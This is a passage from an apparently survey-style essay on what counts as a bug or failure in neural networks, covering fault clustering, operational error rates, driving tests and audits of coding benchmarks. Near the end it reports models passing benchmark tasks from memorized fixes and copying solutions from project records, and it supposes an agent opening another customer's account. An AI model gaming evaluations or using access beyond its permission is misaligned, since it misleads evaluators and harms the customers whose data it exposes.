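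The clustering programs also have settings, such as the minimum cluster size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each network and chose one using two standard scores. Both scores are high when images lie close to others in their own cluster and far from those in other clusters. The team also looked at charts of the features within each cluster to see whether its images shared a pattern. These steps help find well-separated groups of similar images, but such a group need not have a single cause. Reporting the number of clusters under several good settings would show how much the estimate depends on the settings.

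Aghababaeyan and colleagues deleted the images that HDBSCAN left unclustered, which made up between 3% and 9% of the mispredicted test images. They say this makes their count an underestimate, which they consider acceptable because they think frequent problems matter more. But a rare problem can matter too. In a medical system, the leftover image might come from the only patient with an implant. Deleting these images could also change the count a lot. If each had its own cause, the SVHN network would have 360 faults instead of 147, and the invented classifier would have 32 instead of 12. The deletion also fits badly with their statement that a misprediction implies a fault, because their count assigns no fault to these images.

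### Erroneous properties

Clustering looks for a common cause after the failures have occurred, but a tester who makes new inputs by altering existing ones already knows which change produced each failure. In *See the Forest, not Trees* (2024), Yuan, Wang and Su proposed counting the kinds of change that cause failures. If darkening an image makes a network change its answer, brightness is an "erroneous property" of the network and counts as one error, however many darkened images fail.

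They define a transformation as a change that consistently affects one property across different inputs, and that no other transformation affects. It can be weak or strong, so turning an image by 30 degrees and by 90 degrees are both rotation. Let *tₛ*(*x*) be the input *x* after transformation *t* at strength *s*. The property that *t* changes is erroneous for a network *h* if

*h*(*tₛ*(*x*)) ≠ *h*(*x*) for at least one input *x* and one strength *s*.

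This is a metamorphic relation with a different way of counting the violations.

Earlier testing studies usually had fewer than ten transformations, too few to show whether a search was neglecting most of them. Yuan and colleagues made thousands more with generative networks, which turn lists of numbers into pictures. They calculated how each pixel changes when the numbers change, and used this to find directions in which to move the numbers. One direction might turn an animal's head and another might open its mouth. They discarded directions that were too similar to one another and kept those that could change the tested networks' answers.

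Eighteen doctoral students then compared pairs of changes. They judged by majority vote that 94% of the transformations they checked made the same kind of change in different pictures, and that 95% of the pairs of different transformations did differ. The students did not check whether the altered pictures kept their labels.

The study covered eight networks trained on four image collections. It tested each network with 1,988 transformations, 44 of them from earlier work, for a total of about 8,000 across the collections.

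### Stuck on a few kinds of change

Yuan and colleagues first varied the number of available transformations from 10 to 1,000 and found that having more did not produce more failing inputs. When the testing program built new images on earlier altered ones, the number of failing inputs fell at first and then levelled off. A tester could not tell from that number alone whether the program had tried 10 transformations or 1,000.

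Yuan and colleagues then made all 1,988 transformations available and let the search run for up to 10,000 attempts. It kept finding failing inputs, but the number of erroneous properties they revealed levelled off short of the total. Yuan and colleagues explain that once a series of changes moves an input into a region where the network errs, further small changes tend to leave it there. Discovery would have slowed somewhat anyway, because the program picked transformations at random and an increasing share of those it picked had already caused a failure.

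To fix this, they stopped using a transformation after its first failure. In most cases, the search then found every erroneous property in fewer than twice as many attempts as properties.

### Repairs that make other changes riskier

Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned each network by training it further on all the failing inputs from the search. The average loss fell, as intended, but the loss rose for about 30% of the transformations in all eight networks. Those transformations had produced few of the failing inputs, so they had little influence on the average.

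Yuan and colleagues describe the networks as "more fragile" to these transformations. That description is too strong to apply to every transformation, because a higher loss doesn't necessarily change any answers. If a network's probability for the right class falls from 90% to 70%, the loss rises but the answer stays the same. Yuan and colleagues note this and also measured how often random changes of each kind altered an answer. The table gives this rate for the least harmful and the most harmful transformation, averaged over the eight networks.

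| | Least harmful transformation | Most harmful transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.3% | 81.2% |
| After fine-tuning on all failing inputs together | 10.6% | 93.0% |
| After fine-tuning with a separate loss for each transformation | 7.2% | 62.3% |

The rate for the most harmful transformation rose in seven of the eight networks after ordinary fine-tuning, so there was some damage. Giving every transformation equal weight avoided this damage, and the networks kept their original accuracy on the standard test images.

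Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that many properties are "mutually exclusive", so protecting a network against one change exposes it to another. When the loss for one transformation fell, the loss rose for about 50% of the others. But we would expect roughly the same result if training on one change affected the rest at random. The success of the separate losses suggests that many of the conflicts are avoidable.

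### Does an erroneous property count faults?

A property counts as erroneous if even one answer changes. A network that fails on one darkened image out of 500 and a network that fails on 450 therefore both have one error for brightness, although any developer would want to know which network they had. The rates in the table distinguish such cases.

The study could not use the count to compare networks, because Yuan and colleagues had selected transformations that caused failures. All 44 of the older transformations caused failures in all eight networks, so a tester using only those would have given every network the same score. The total also rises if the tester adds transformations to the list or splits one into several, for instance by listing turning left and turning right separately. Because the total depends on the list as well as the network, it is best to compare networks on the same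 transformations at the same strengths.

The strength limit is also necessary because a strong change can alter the true label. Turning a 6 upside down, for example, makes it a 9. If a classifier labels both images correctly, rotation counts as an erroneous property even though the classifier made no mistake. Yuan and colleagues report seeing no unnatural or unrecognisable images among those they generated, but a natural, recognisable image can still have a different true label from the original.

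Several erroneous properties may also share one cause. If a steering network was trained without photographs of roads at night, it may fail when a tester lowers the brightness, reduces the contrast or adds cloud. Those are three erroneous properties, but training the network on night photographs might remove all of them. The definition seems most useful as a checklist for testers, so that they don't spend all their time on one kind of change.

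### Regions of the input space

A tester can also group the inputs before looking for failures. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) groups all the available inputs, including those the network gets right, by their features. It does this without using the network under test, so the same groups can be used to test several networks that do the same task.

TopoMap tries many combinations of methods for shortening the inputs and grouping them. For each combination, it trains a second network, as a stand-in for a person, to recognise the region that an input belongs to. It keeps the combination with the highest accuracy on the pair of regions that are hardest for the network to tell apart. This tests the groups more strictly than the scores used for the fault clusters, because the regions must be recognisable from the original inputs. It still does not show that failures in the same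 region have the same cause.

Unlike the clustering study, De Vita and colleagues compared their regions with faults whose cause they knew, because they had planted them with DeepCrime. They looked for the regions whose inputs exposed each fault. In a set of road images for steering, combinations of one to five regions were enough to expose every planted fault, and a single region was often enough. They report a killing probability of 100% with 9% of the inputs, against 65% for the same number of inputs chosen at random.

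This is good evidence that the failures from one human mistake tend to lie close together. It doesn't show that each region represents one mistake, because several planted faults could show up in the same region, for instance one full of difficult images. The team also combined regions based on how well they exposed the faults, but a tester looking for an unknown fault would not know which regions to choose.

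### Concepts and error slices

Clusters and regions have no names. A developer who learns that cluster 7 contains 15 images still has to work out what they have in common. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, used CLIP, which can compare pictures with phrases, to find the ten concepts that best match each image. They then calculated a concept failure ratio from the training images:

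CFR(concept) = failing images with the concept / all images with the concept.

If 2,000 training photographs match "snow" and the network gets 300 of them wrong, the ratio for snow is 0.15. CAFD combines these ratios with other clues, such as how uncertain the network is and whether the most similar training images have the label it predicts, to rank unlabelled images. People can then start by labelling the images most likely to reveal faults. If a network makes hardly any errors on its training images, the ratios may be less helpful because nearly all of them would be close to zero.

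To evaluate the ranking, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used the clusters of Aghababaeyan and colleagues as their count of faults. They found 319 faults in a CIFAR-10 network, 690 in a network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 5,801 in an ImageNet network. If *b* is the number of images that people can afford to label, *F* the total number of faults and *Fₜ* the number found, the fault detection rate is

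*Fₜ* / min(*b*, *F*).

With 100 labelled CIFAR-10 images, CAFD's rate was 0.75, so it reached 75 clusters, about 10% more than the 68 reached by DATIS, the best of the five other methods at that budget. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report this as a 22% improvement, which is the share of the remaining gap that CAFD closed, (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68). With 300 images, the rates of 0.57 and 0.56 correspond to about 171 and 168 clusters. CAFD had the highest rate for every network and budget, although often by a small margin.

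They also call the clusters distinct root causes, but the original retraining experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. It is hard to believe that 5,801 separate things went wrong in building one ImageNet network. The comparison still shows that CAFD finds more varied failures, as long as VGG-16's features are a reasonable guide to variety.

The concept failure ratio resembles a measure used in error-slice discovery, in which machine learning researchers look for slices of the data where a network's error rate is unusually high. A slice is a subgroup that people can describe, such as "wolves without snow". A tester can't calculate an error rate from a cluster made only of mispredictions, because the calculation also requires the number of correct predictions in the subgroup.

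Suppose one of the invented classifier's 12 clusters contains 15 misread 7s with a bar through the stem. The cluster would look the same whether the test set had 20 barred 7s or 750. With 20, the classifier gets 75% of them wrong, and its developers should probably collect more. With 750, it gets 2% of them wrong, the same as for all digits, and the bar is unlikely to be the problem.

Counting the bad slices does not give the number of faults either, because slices overlap. A faint, barred 7 belongs to both the slice of faint digits and the slice of barred 7s, so a tester who adds up the bad slices will count it twice. Small slices can also have high error rates by chance, especially when a program searches through thousands of descriptions, so testers need to check a suspicious slice on new images. If the error rate stays high, the slice still does not reveal what went wrong during development,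 but developers can tell from its description what kind of images to collect.

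## 2019 to 2026: A failure as a missed requirement

An error slice shows developers how often their network fails on faint digits, but they need a requirement to judge whether that is too often. In 2019, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, from the AI company DeepMind, used such a requirement to define a bug as any behaviour "inconsistent with the specification", meaning the intended functionality of the system.

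DeepMind defines a specification as a mathematical relationship that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs. Examples include local robustness, safety constraints and consistency with the laws of physics, so a network that predicts the swing of a pendulum might have to conserve energy. Most earlier definitions of a bug fit DeepMind's once someone supplies the matching specification. Without a specification, DeepMind's definition, like that of Zhang and colleagues, can't be used to count bugs, and DeepMind concedes that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely. Researchers have since tried to derive requirements from how people will use a network, what people can see, and what the machine containing the network has to do.

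### Error rates in use

Developers usually split one collection of data into training images and test images. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, object that this leaves nobody having said what conditions the network must handle. They propose treating the make-up of the test set as a requirement, to be agreed before development starts. Their example is a network that tells pedestrians from vehicles:

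| Conditions | Share of use | Pedestrians to recognise | Vehicles to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The daytime figures favour pedestrians because more of them are out then. The invented numbers show why a single overall limit is not enough, although nobody would let a real car miss one pedestrian in ten. If pedestrians appear in the same proportions as the conditions, the table requires the network to recognise 88% of them overall. A network that recognised every pedestrian by day but only 70% at night would also average 88%.

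The same thing can happen with the invented digit classifier. Its 98% accuracy meets a requirement of 97%. Suppose the requirement also limits the error rate for each digit to 5%, and that 1,000 of the 10,000 test images are 7s, of which the classifier misreads 90. Its 9% error rate on 7s breaks that limit. None of the 90 mispredictions is a failure by itself under this requirement, since the classifier could misread 50 of the 7s and still meet it.

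Checking a required error rate also takes enough images. If the test set had only 100 images of 7s and the classifier misclassified nine, the error rate would again be 9%. But a classifier with a true error rate of 5% would misclassify nine or more about one time in 16, so the evidence against the classifier would be fairly weak.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, give a general formula for the error rate in use. It relies on the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs that a system meets in use. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and calculate

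*λ* = Σᵢ *Op*ᵢ · *λ*ᵢ,

where *Op*ᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in region *i*, *λ*ᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that region, and *λ* is the probability that it misclassifies the next input.

Suppose the digit classifier's inputs fall into three regions. The table compares its test set with inputs from a parcel depot where rain often wets the labels.

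| Region | Error rate | Share of test set | Share at depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digits | 1% | 92% | 80% |
| Faint digits | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Smudged digits | 24% | 2% | 10% |
| All digits | | 2.0% errors | 4.2% errors |

On the test set, *λ* is 0.92 × 1% + 0.06 × 10% + 0.02 × 24%, or 2.0%, which gives the 200 mispredictions. At the depot it is 4.2%. If the requirement is at most 3% errors, the network meets it on the test set but not at the depot, even though its weights are the same. Under this definition, whether a network fails depends on the conditions where it is used, so a change in the weather could cause a failure.

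In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a region's error rate covered slightly altered copies of images as well as the originals. A CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 8.5% had an estimated error rate in use of 23.4%, because it did badly on the altered copies. An MNIST network had a test error of 2.4% and an estimated error rate in use of 3.7%. The MNIST estimate would have been 10.7% if they had weighted every region equally.

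These estimates depend on the available images being typical of use, although developers often collect equal numbers from each category on purpose. They also depend on the constant-label assumption, that every input in a region has the same true label. Where a region contains no labelled image, the method takes a vote among the network's own answers to random samples from it, so a region where the network is mostly wrong would count as one where it is mostly right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest paying people to label such regions, if someone can find them. The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of values in an input, so for images they evaluated only the most common regions.

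The operational profile also affects which failures are worth looking for. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers who ignore it may spend their budget on adversarial examples that will rarely occur in use. That is a fair criticism of a generator that reports thousands of failures on noise no camera produces. But a rare failure can still be serious, as with the patient who had an implant. Requirements can allow for this by setting separate limits for different mistakes. In Zhao and colleagues' traffic-light example, mistaking red for green is a safety problem, while mistaking green for red only delays traffic.

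### What people can see

A limit of 3% or 5% still needs a basis. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance as the standard. Under this standard, if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

To apply this to frost, blur and glare alike, they needed one scale for all of them. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing score of picture quality that is 1 when the altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as it gets worse. The visual change from *x* to *x*′ is

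Δ(*x*, *x*′) = 1 − VIF(*x*, *x*′),

or 0 if people could not see the change or if it improved the picture.

About 2,000 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, then looked at photographs for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. For each of eight kinds of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers measured how much visual change it took for people to do significantly worse. With frost, accuracy held up to a change of 0.84, and answers stayed consistent with those given for the originals up to 0.91. On the smaller, blurrier pictures of CIFAR-10, both limits were 0.61, so a limit measured on one collection of images can't be assumed to hold for another.

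Within these ranges, a network must meet two requirements. Its accuracy on the altered images must be at least as high as on the originals. It must also keep its original answer as often across the whole range as it does after the slightest changes, and a tester can check this without labels. Both requirements concern rates, so one changed answer is not a failure. This makes them less strict than local robustness, though they cover visible changes.

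The accuracy requirement compares a network's accuracy on altered images only with its own accuracy on the originals. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network passes even though it is right about only one in three original images and one in three altered images. A developer would need a separate requirement to rule out such an inaccurate network.

Hu and colleagues checked 13 networks and report that none satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. Some fell well short. One CIFAR-10 network recognised cars with 99.4% accuracy on the originals and 91.3% after changes in contrast that people tolerated. Other results are less informative. ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet network, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. Given that uncertainty, passing with 95% confidence required accuracy about one point higher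 on noisy photographs than on the originals. ResNet50 was already right on 99.5% of the originals, so no network with that accuracy and uncertainty could have passed. Allowing a small drop, say one point, would have made the test fairer.

After JPEG compression, a network that ranked second of seven on the accuracy requirement ranked last on consistency, and its figures are hard to explain. It was wrong on 0.6% of the original images and 3.4% of the compressed ones. An answer to a yes-or-no question can change only if it was wrong before or after compression, so at most 4% of the network's answers could have changed, yet the reported figure is about 6%. Unless the two checks used quite different images, at least one of these numbers seems to be wrong.

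The human limits also depend on the size of the experiment. With more participants, the researchers could have detected smaller drops in human performance, which would have narrowed the tolerated ranges. The viewing time of a fifth of a second matters as well, since a driver can often look for longer.

Still, the approach uses measurements to justify choosing one strength of fog or frost over another, which most robustness tests don't do. It suits tasks that people do well. It requires nothing of a car's network in fog so thick that human drivers crash, although that may be when passengers most need the network to work.

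### What the whole car does

A steering network's angles matter mainly because they affect where the car ends up. In Khlaaf's example of a safety requirement, a self-driving car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A tester cannot check this requirement by comparing steering angles with labels, because it depends on the car's speed and on who else is on the road.

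In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) asked how well a network's steering angles predict what happens to the car. In offline testing, a network receives a fixed series of images, and the tester measures how far its angles are from the correct ones. In online testing, the network steers a car, here in a commercial driving simulator, and the tester watches for safety violations. They used three networks from the Udacity competition that also supplied DeepTest's networks, and ran more than 700 driving scenarios in about 350 hours of simulation.

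Large prediction errors in offline testing always led to severe safety violations online, but many of the violations occurred in scenarios where the prediction errors had been small. An earlier study by the same team, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), had found the same pattern with two of the networks. Whenever offline and online tests disagreed, the offline result made the network look safer.

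The team's explanation is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a car travels at 36 kilometres an hour and its network's errors leave it pointing one degree to the right of the lane. It drifts about 17 centimetres a second and is a metre off course after six seconds. A second network might make errors of the same size that alternate between left and right, and keep its car in the lane. Both networks have the same average error in offline testing. Offline, a network's mistakes also have no effect on the next image it receives, because that image was recorded from a car that was in the right place. Online, the drifting car's camera sends the network a view from near the edge of the lane, which may have been rare in its training data.

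Simulation is slow, so Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as particular roads or weather, under which the faster offline test could replace it. They found none where the two kinds of test agreed with a probability above 71%, and they conclude that developers cannot in practice use offline results to reduce the time spent on online testing. This may be slightly too pessimistic. If large errors always lead to violations, a developer can skip the simulator and reject any network that makes them, although small errors are not enough to justify accepting a network.

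DeepTest reported thousands of erroneous behaviours, each a bad steering angle for a single image. Ul Haq and colleagues measured the average error over a whole drive. Their finding that large errors lead to violations doesn't show that DeepTest's failures would have caused crashes, because a network that is wrong about one image may correct itself at the next, a fraction of a second later. Finding out would require testing those images as part of a drive.

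Both verdicts depend on limits, one on the average error and one on how far the car may stray from the centre of its lane. A stricter limit on the average error might have caught more violations, but it might also have rejected some safe drives. The limit on straying at least has a physical meaning, unlike DeepTest's limit, which was a multiple of the network's own error.

### Testing to improve a network

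If some errors are acceptable, finding one more misprediction may not matter much. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) use this to argue for a different definition of testing. Zhang and colleagues had defined it as any activity designed to reveal machine learning bugs. Ghamizi and colleagues reply that correctness is not an absolute requirement for a network, so bugs are tolerable as long as their proportion stays "within a given statistical envelope". Near-copies of a misclassified image also tend to fail in the same way, so the tester learns less from each further one. Developers can also use the failing tests to retrain the network.

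For these reasons, they broaden the aim of testing beyond finding bugs. They define testing as any activity designed to "reveal or engineer" bugs that developers could use to improve the network. "Engineer" covers adversarial examples made for training.

Ghamizi and colleagues applied this standard to 30 papers from leading software engineering venues, published between 2018 and 2022. In 21 of them, the proposed method did not improve the network's correctness, robustness or performance on somewhat different data. Nineteen of the 21 generated new test inputs and, according to Ghamizi and colleagues, evaluated them only by how much they raised coverage. None of the 30 papers measured whether its inputs helped the network handle data from a different source. Wang and colleagues had made a similar complaint two years earlier about adversarial examples and retraining.

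A practical advantage of the new standard is that two teams can both retrain the network and measure its accuracy on a separate set of images, even if they disagree about whether 150 misread 7s are one bug or 150. Ghamizi and colleagues recommend that this set match the conditions in which people will use the network, which brings back the operational profile.

The definition leaves out testing done only to decide whether to accept a network, which inspectors and buyers do all the time. If the parcel depot measures an error rate of 4.2% and sends the classifier back, it has tested the classifier, even if it has no interest in improving it and kept no list of the images that failed. Improvement is also a poor sign that a tester has found the original fault, since GPT-4's repairs restored a network's accuracy without undoing the planted mistake. And the definition still contains the word "bug".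 Ghamizi and colleagues changed what testers should do with bugs, but they still relied on the mismatch between prediction and label to define one.

### Who sets the requirement

A tolerated error rate can also serve as an excuse. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that programmers described bugs as inevitable, "natural hazards of any substantial system". If bugs can't be prevented, nobody has to answer for the harm they cause. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper and co-authors, applies her argument to machine learning. They say the excuse is more plausible there because some errors do follow from the statistical nature of the method.

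Their example is an imaginary system for detecting skin cancer that should be right 94% of the time, according to its developers' tests. If it achieves 94% in use, the developers can say they expected the 6% of diagnoses that were wrong. If it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug, when the real cause may be negligence or a poor choice of training data. Either way, a misdiagnosed patient gets no explanation.

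Part of this objection is an argument for stating requirements. If the developers have promised an error rate of at most 6% and the system reaches 9%, they have broken that promise, whatever they call the extra errors. What counts as inevitable also changes over time. Cooper and co-authors note that as debugging tools improve, a bug that was once unavoidable can become a careless one. The limit can then be tightened.

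The objection is stronger for errors within the limit. Suppose the system examines 1,000 patients and makes 60 errors, exactly as promised, but 30 of them affect the 100 patients with the darkest skin. The error rate is 30% for those patients and about 3% for the rest, yet the system meets the overall requirement. A limit for each group would expose the problem, as the limit for each digit exposed the 7s, but only if somebody thinks of the group beforehand and has the authority to require that limit.

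People also disagree about requirements for ordinary software. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) describes a user who is baffled by a statistics program's error message and regards it as a bug, while the developer finds the message clear and regards it as intended behaviour. The paper adds that published guidelines for sorting bug reports from other complaints avoid the question of who has to agree that the behaviour is wrong.

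In a 2024 essay, *What Is a 'Bug'?*, Widder and Le Goues argue that what counts as a bug usually depends on power. Something becomes a bug when people agree that it is one, and clients with money and engineers with expertise have the most influence over that agreement. Widder and Le Goues cite a study of 115 software engineers' ethical concerns, which ranged from a numerical bug that could kill crane operators to doubts about working for a military contractor at all. Many of the engineers struggled to get support for even simple fixes, sometimes because the client had not asked for them.

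The collections of known bugs used in research contain problems that a project's maintainers understood and thought worth fixing. The same is presumably true of the real faults in neural networks that Humbatova and others gathered from GitHub and Stack Overflow. A problem that affected only a few users, or users who did not write to developers, would be less likely to appear in these collections.

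Whether a classifier has a bug is partly a question of fact. People with opposite interests can count the images and agree on whether it misreads more than 5% of its 7s. But someone has to judge whether 5% is the right limit, whether to count 7s separately, and which images are typical of use. Widder and Le Goues ask researchers to state and justify such choices openly so that others can challenge them.

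Their most telling example comes from Pittsburgh, where food delivery robots waited for crossing signals on the ramps between pavement and road. The robots blocked people in wheelchairs, leaving them stranded in the traffic lane. Widder and Le Goues say that this is surely a bug. Yet waiting for the signal is sensible, so the robots may have done what their makers intended, in which case they met their specification. DeepMind refers to properties that a system's designers and users want, but the people in wheelchairs were neither designers nor users of the robots.

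Khlaaf distinguishes a system's requirements from its safety. She criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what they intended, because what they intended may itself cause harm. Safety analysts start with the conditions in which a system will operate and the people it could hurt there, then derive further requirements from those hazards. An analyst who had listed everyone who uses kerb ramps could have written the missing requirement before any robot stopped on one.

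## 2023 to 2026: Language models and agents, where many answers are acceptable

To measure an error rate, a tester has to decide which answers are errors. A tester can check a digit classifier's answers against labels, but a single request to a language model, a network trained to continue text, may have thousands of acceptable replies. Suppose the parcel depot uses a language model to answer emails, and a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. If it is scheduled for Tuesday morning, "On Tuesday" and "Tuesday, before noon" are both acceptable. A tester who compared replies word for word with one reference answer would reject nearly all the acceptable ones. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds that people may not even agree on what a correct reply looks like.

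The same email can also get different replies on different days, because these systems usually choose each word partly at random. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example from programming in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the tasks with mixed results, it makes more sense to report a failure rate than to say that the model succeeds or fails.

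Many language models now work as agents, which can use tools such as a web browser and take a series of actions. An agent may fail in one of these actions even when its final reply is correct. For example, the depot would still have a problem if its agent found the right delivery date by opening another customer's account.

### The same question in other words

A tester who doesn't know the right reply can still use a metamorphic relation, such as the rule that a paraphrase should get the same answer as the original. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports that GPT-4 broke this rule when asked whether one sentence follows from another. It answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" (the sentence does follow) for a paraphrase. "Neutral" was right, because the text didn't show whether the man it described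 was performing or just playing at home.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from 44 papers. They used 36 of them to run about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since overtaken. On average, 18% of the tests failed. People checked 937 of the failures, and Terragni reports that about 62% were real. In the others, the change to the input had altered its meaning, or the two answers differed but were both acceptable. If the same share held for all the failures, the true failure rate would be about 11%.

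For longer replies, the tester must also decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues used a similarity score from another language model, which Terragni says effectively makes the score part of the oracle. The method also shares a weakness with the concolic oracle, because a model passes if it gives the same wrong answer to both versions. Checking answers against labels caught more faults overall, but checking the relations caught some that the labels had missed.

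### A second model as judge

If a right answer is known but the model may phrase it in any way, testers often ask a second language model to judge whether the reply matches. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EMBERS*, did this for research agents, which break a question into smaller ones, search the web and combine what they find. They started with questions that an agent had answered correctly three times out of three. A language model then reworded the question, or one of the agent's searches, in a way meant to keep the answer the same. A failure is a case where

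*O*(*y*, *a*) = 1 and *O*(*y*′, *a*) = 0.

Here *a* is the known answer, *y* and *y*′ are the agent's answers before and after the change, and *O* is the judge's verdict, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

In a sample of 384 altered questions, people confirmed 88.02% of the judge's verdicts. Whether this is good enough depends on how common failures are. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the judge misjudges 12% of the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones. It would report 88 real failures and 108 false ones, so more than half of its reports would be false. If 500 of the answers were wrong, 440 of the 500 reported failures would be real. A judge that is useful for testing a weak agent may therefore be unreliable for a strong one. In one EMBERS experiment, 502 of 1,233 altered questions led to reported failures, so false reports were probably a smaller problem there.

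The judge also depends on the known answer still being right after the question is changed. People agreed with only 58.59% of its verdicts on questions from a rival tool, DR-Arena. They thought that 28% of that tool's questions still asked for the same thing as the original, so the judge was often comparing a reply with the answer to a different question. Image tests have the same problem when a change to a picture of a 5 turns it into a 6.

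EMBERS did much better, but people judged that about 11% of its questions had lost information needed to answer them. One question about the Eurovision Song Contest lost the year and the scores, so nobody could tell which countries it meant. The rule that makes such details vaguer had the highest failure rate of the nine rules, 66%. Some of those failures may have happened because the question no longer had one answer.

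Chance may explain other failures. An agent that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has about a 51% chance of getting it right three times in a row. It would then fail a fourth attempt one time in five, even if the wording stayed the same. Li and colleagues ran each altered question only once. Running the original questions a fourth time would show how many of their 8,340 reported failures to expect from chance alone.

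### The first mistake in a long run

Before building EMBERS, Li and colleagues studied how research agents make mistakes. They collected 1,932 records of three agents at work and sampled 384 that ended in a wrong answer. In each, they looked for the earliest visible mistake that the agent never corrected and that seemed to lead to the wrong answer.

| Where the first uncorrected mistake occurred | Runs | Example |
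|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the question | 252 (65.6%) | The agent assumed that an Olympics took place after 1984, when the question meant 1932 |
| Searching the web | 93 (24.2%) | The agent found the right page, but its browsing tool left out the passage it needed |
| Final reasoning | 39 (10.2%) | Asked to add two years together, the agent added up their digits |

Developers learn more from this than from a count of wrong answers. If an agent misreads the question at the start, a better search engine won't help much. But in the dictionary's sense, the mistake in the record is a failure at an earlier stage of the run, not a fault, because the agent should have considered 1932 and did not. The fault, if there is one, is whatever in the model, its training or its instructions made the agent misread the question. The same agent might read it correctly on another run.

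Unreadable web pages, which account for 11% of the runs, are the clearest exception. Some may come from an ordinary fault in the browsing tool that a programmer could find and fix. Others occur because the website blocks automated visitors, so the agent did not cause them.

Whether each mistake caused the wrong answer is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues say they relied on reading the records and did not intervene to test causes. Two researchers studied the same 100 runs and agreed on the categories, then divided up the others, so most classifications depend on one researcher's reading. EMBERS could provide a better test, because it can stop a run partway, replace a search and let the agent continue. Li and colleagues used this to cause failures, but a tester could use it to correct the suspected mistake and see whether the agent then reaches the right answer. If it does, the tester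 has found the step that led to the wrong answer, but not why the agent took it.

Developers can improve an agent without knowing the fault, as with GPT-4's repairs to faulty training programs. Li and colleagues trained one model further on records that EMBERS produced. The model then answered 54.5% of a standard set of 824 questions correctly in all three runs, up from 48.5%.

### Tests that reject correct programs

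Computer code seems easier to judge than text, because a tester can run it. SWE-bench Verified, which AI developers have used widely since 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of what needs fixing, then writes a change. The change passes if it satisfies tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. The model does not see these tests.

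OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct program need not have. For one problem, the tests would run only if the program contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the programmers had repaired three faults at once and their tests covered all three. The remaining seven had other flaws.

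OpenAI's summary attributes all 82 to tests that reject correct work, but its fuller account also includes poor descriptions. The mathematical function shows why the two causes are hard to separate. Its tests suited the original repair, but its description left out two-thirds of what the tests required.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark, and the best published score at the time, 80.9%, left about 95 problems unsolved. Flawed problems could therefore account for many of the remaining failures, just as wrong labels matter more when a classifier makes few real errors.

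A pass was not always good evidence either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, so the training data for each included at least part of the benchmark.

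OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher judged 200 of these broken after AI agents reviewed them, and engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

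The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in this benchmark, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these passes are easy to explain, because some broken tasks had tests so incomplete that unfinished work could pass. Models may also have guessed or remembered what other tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

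### More than one right program

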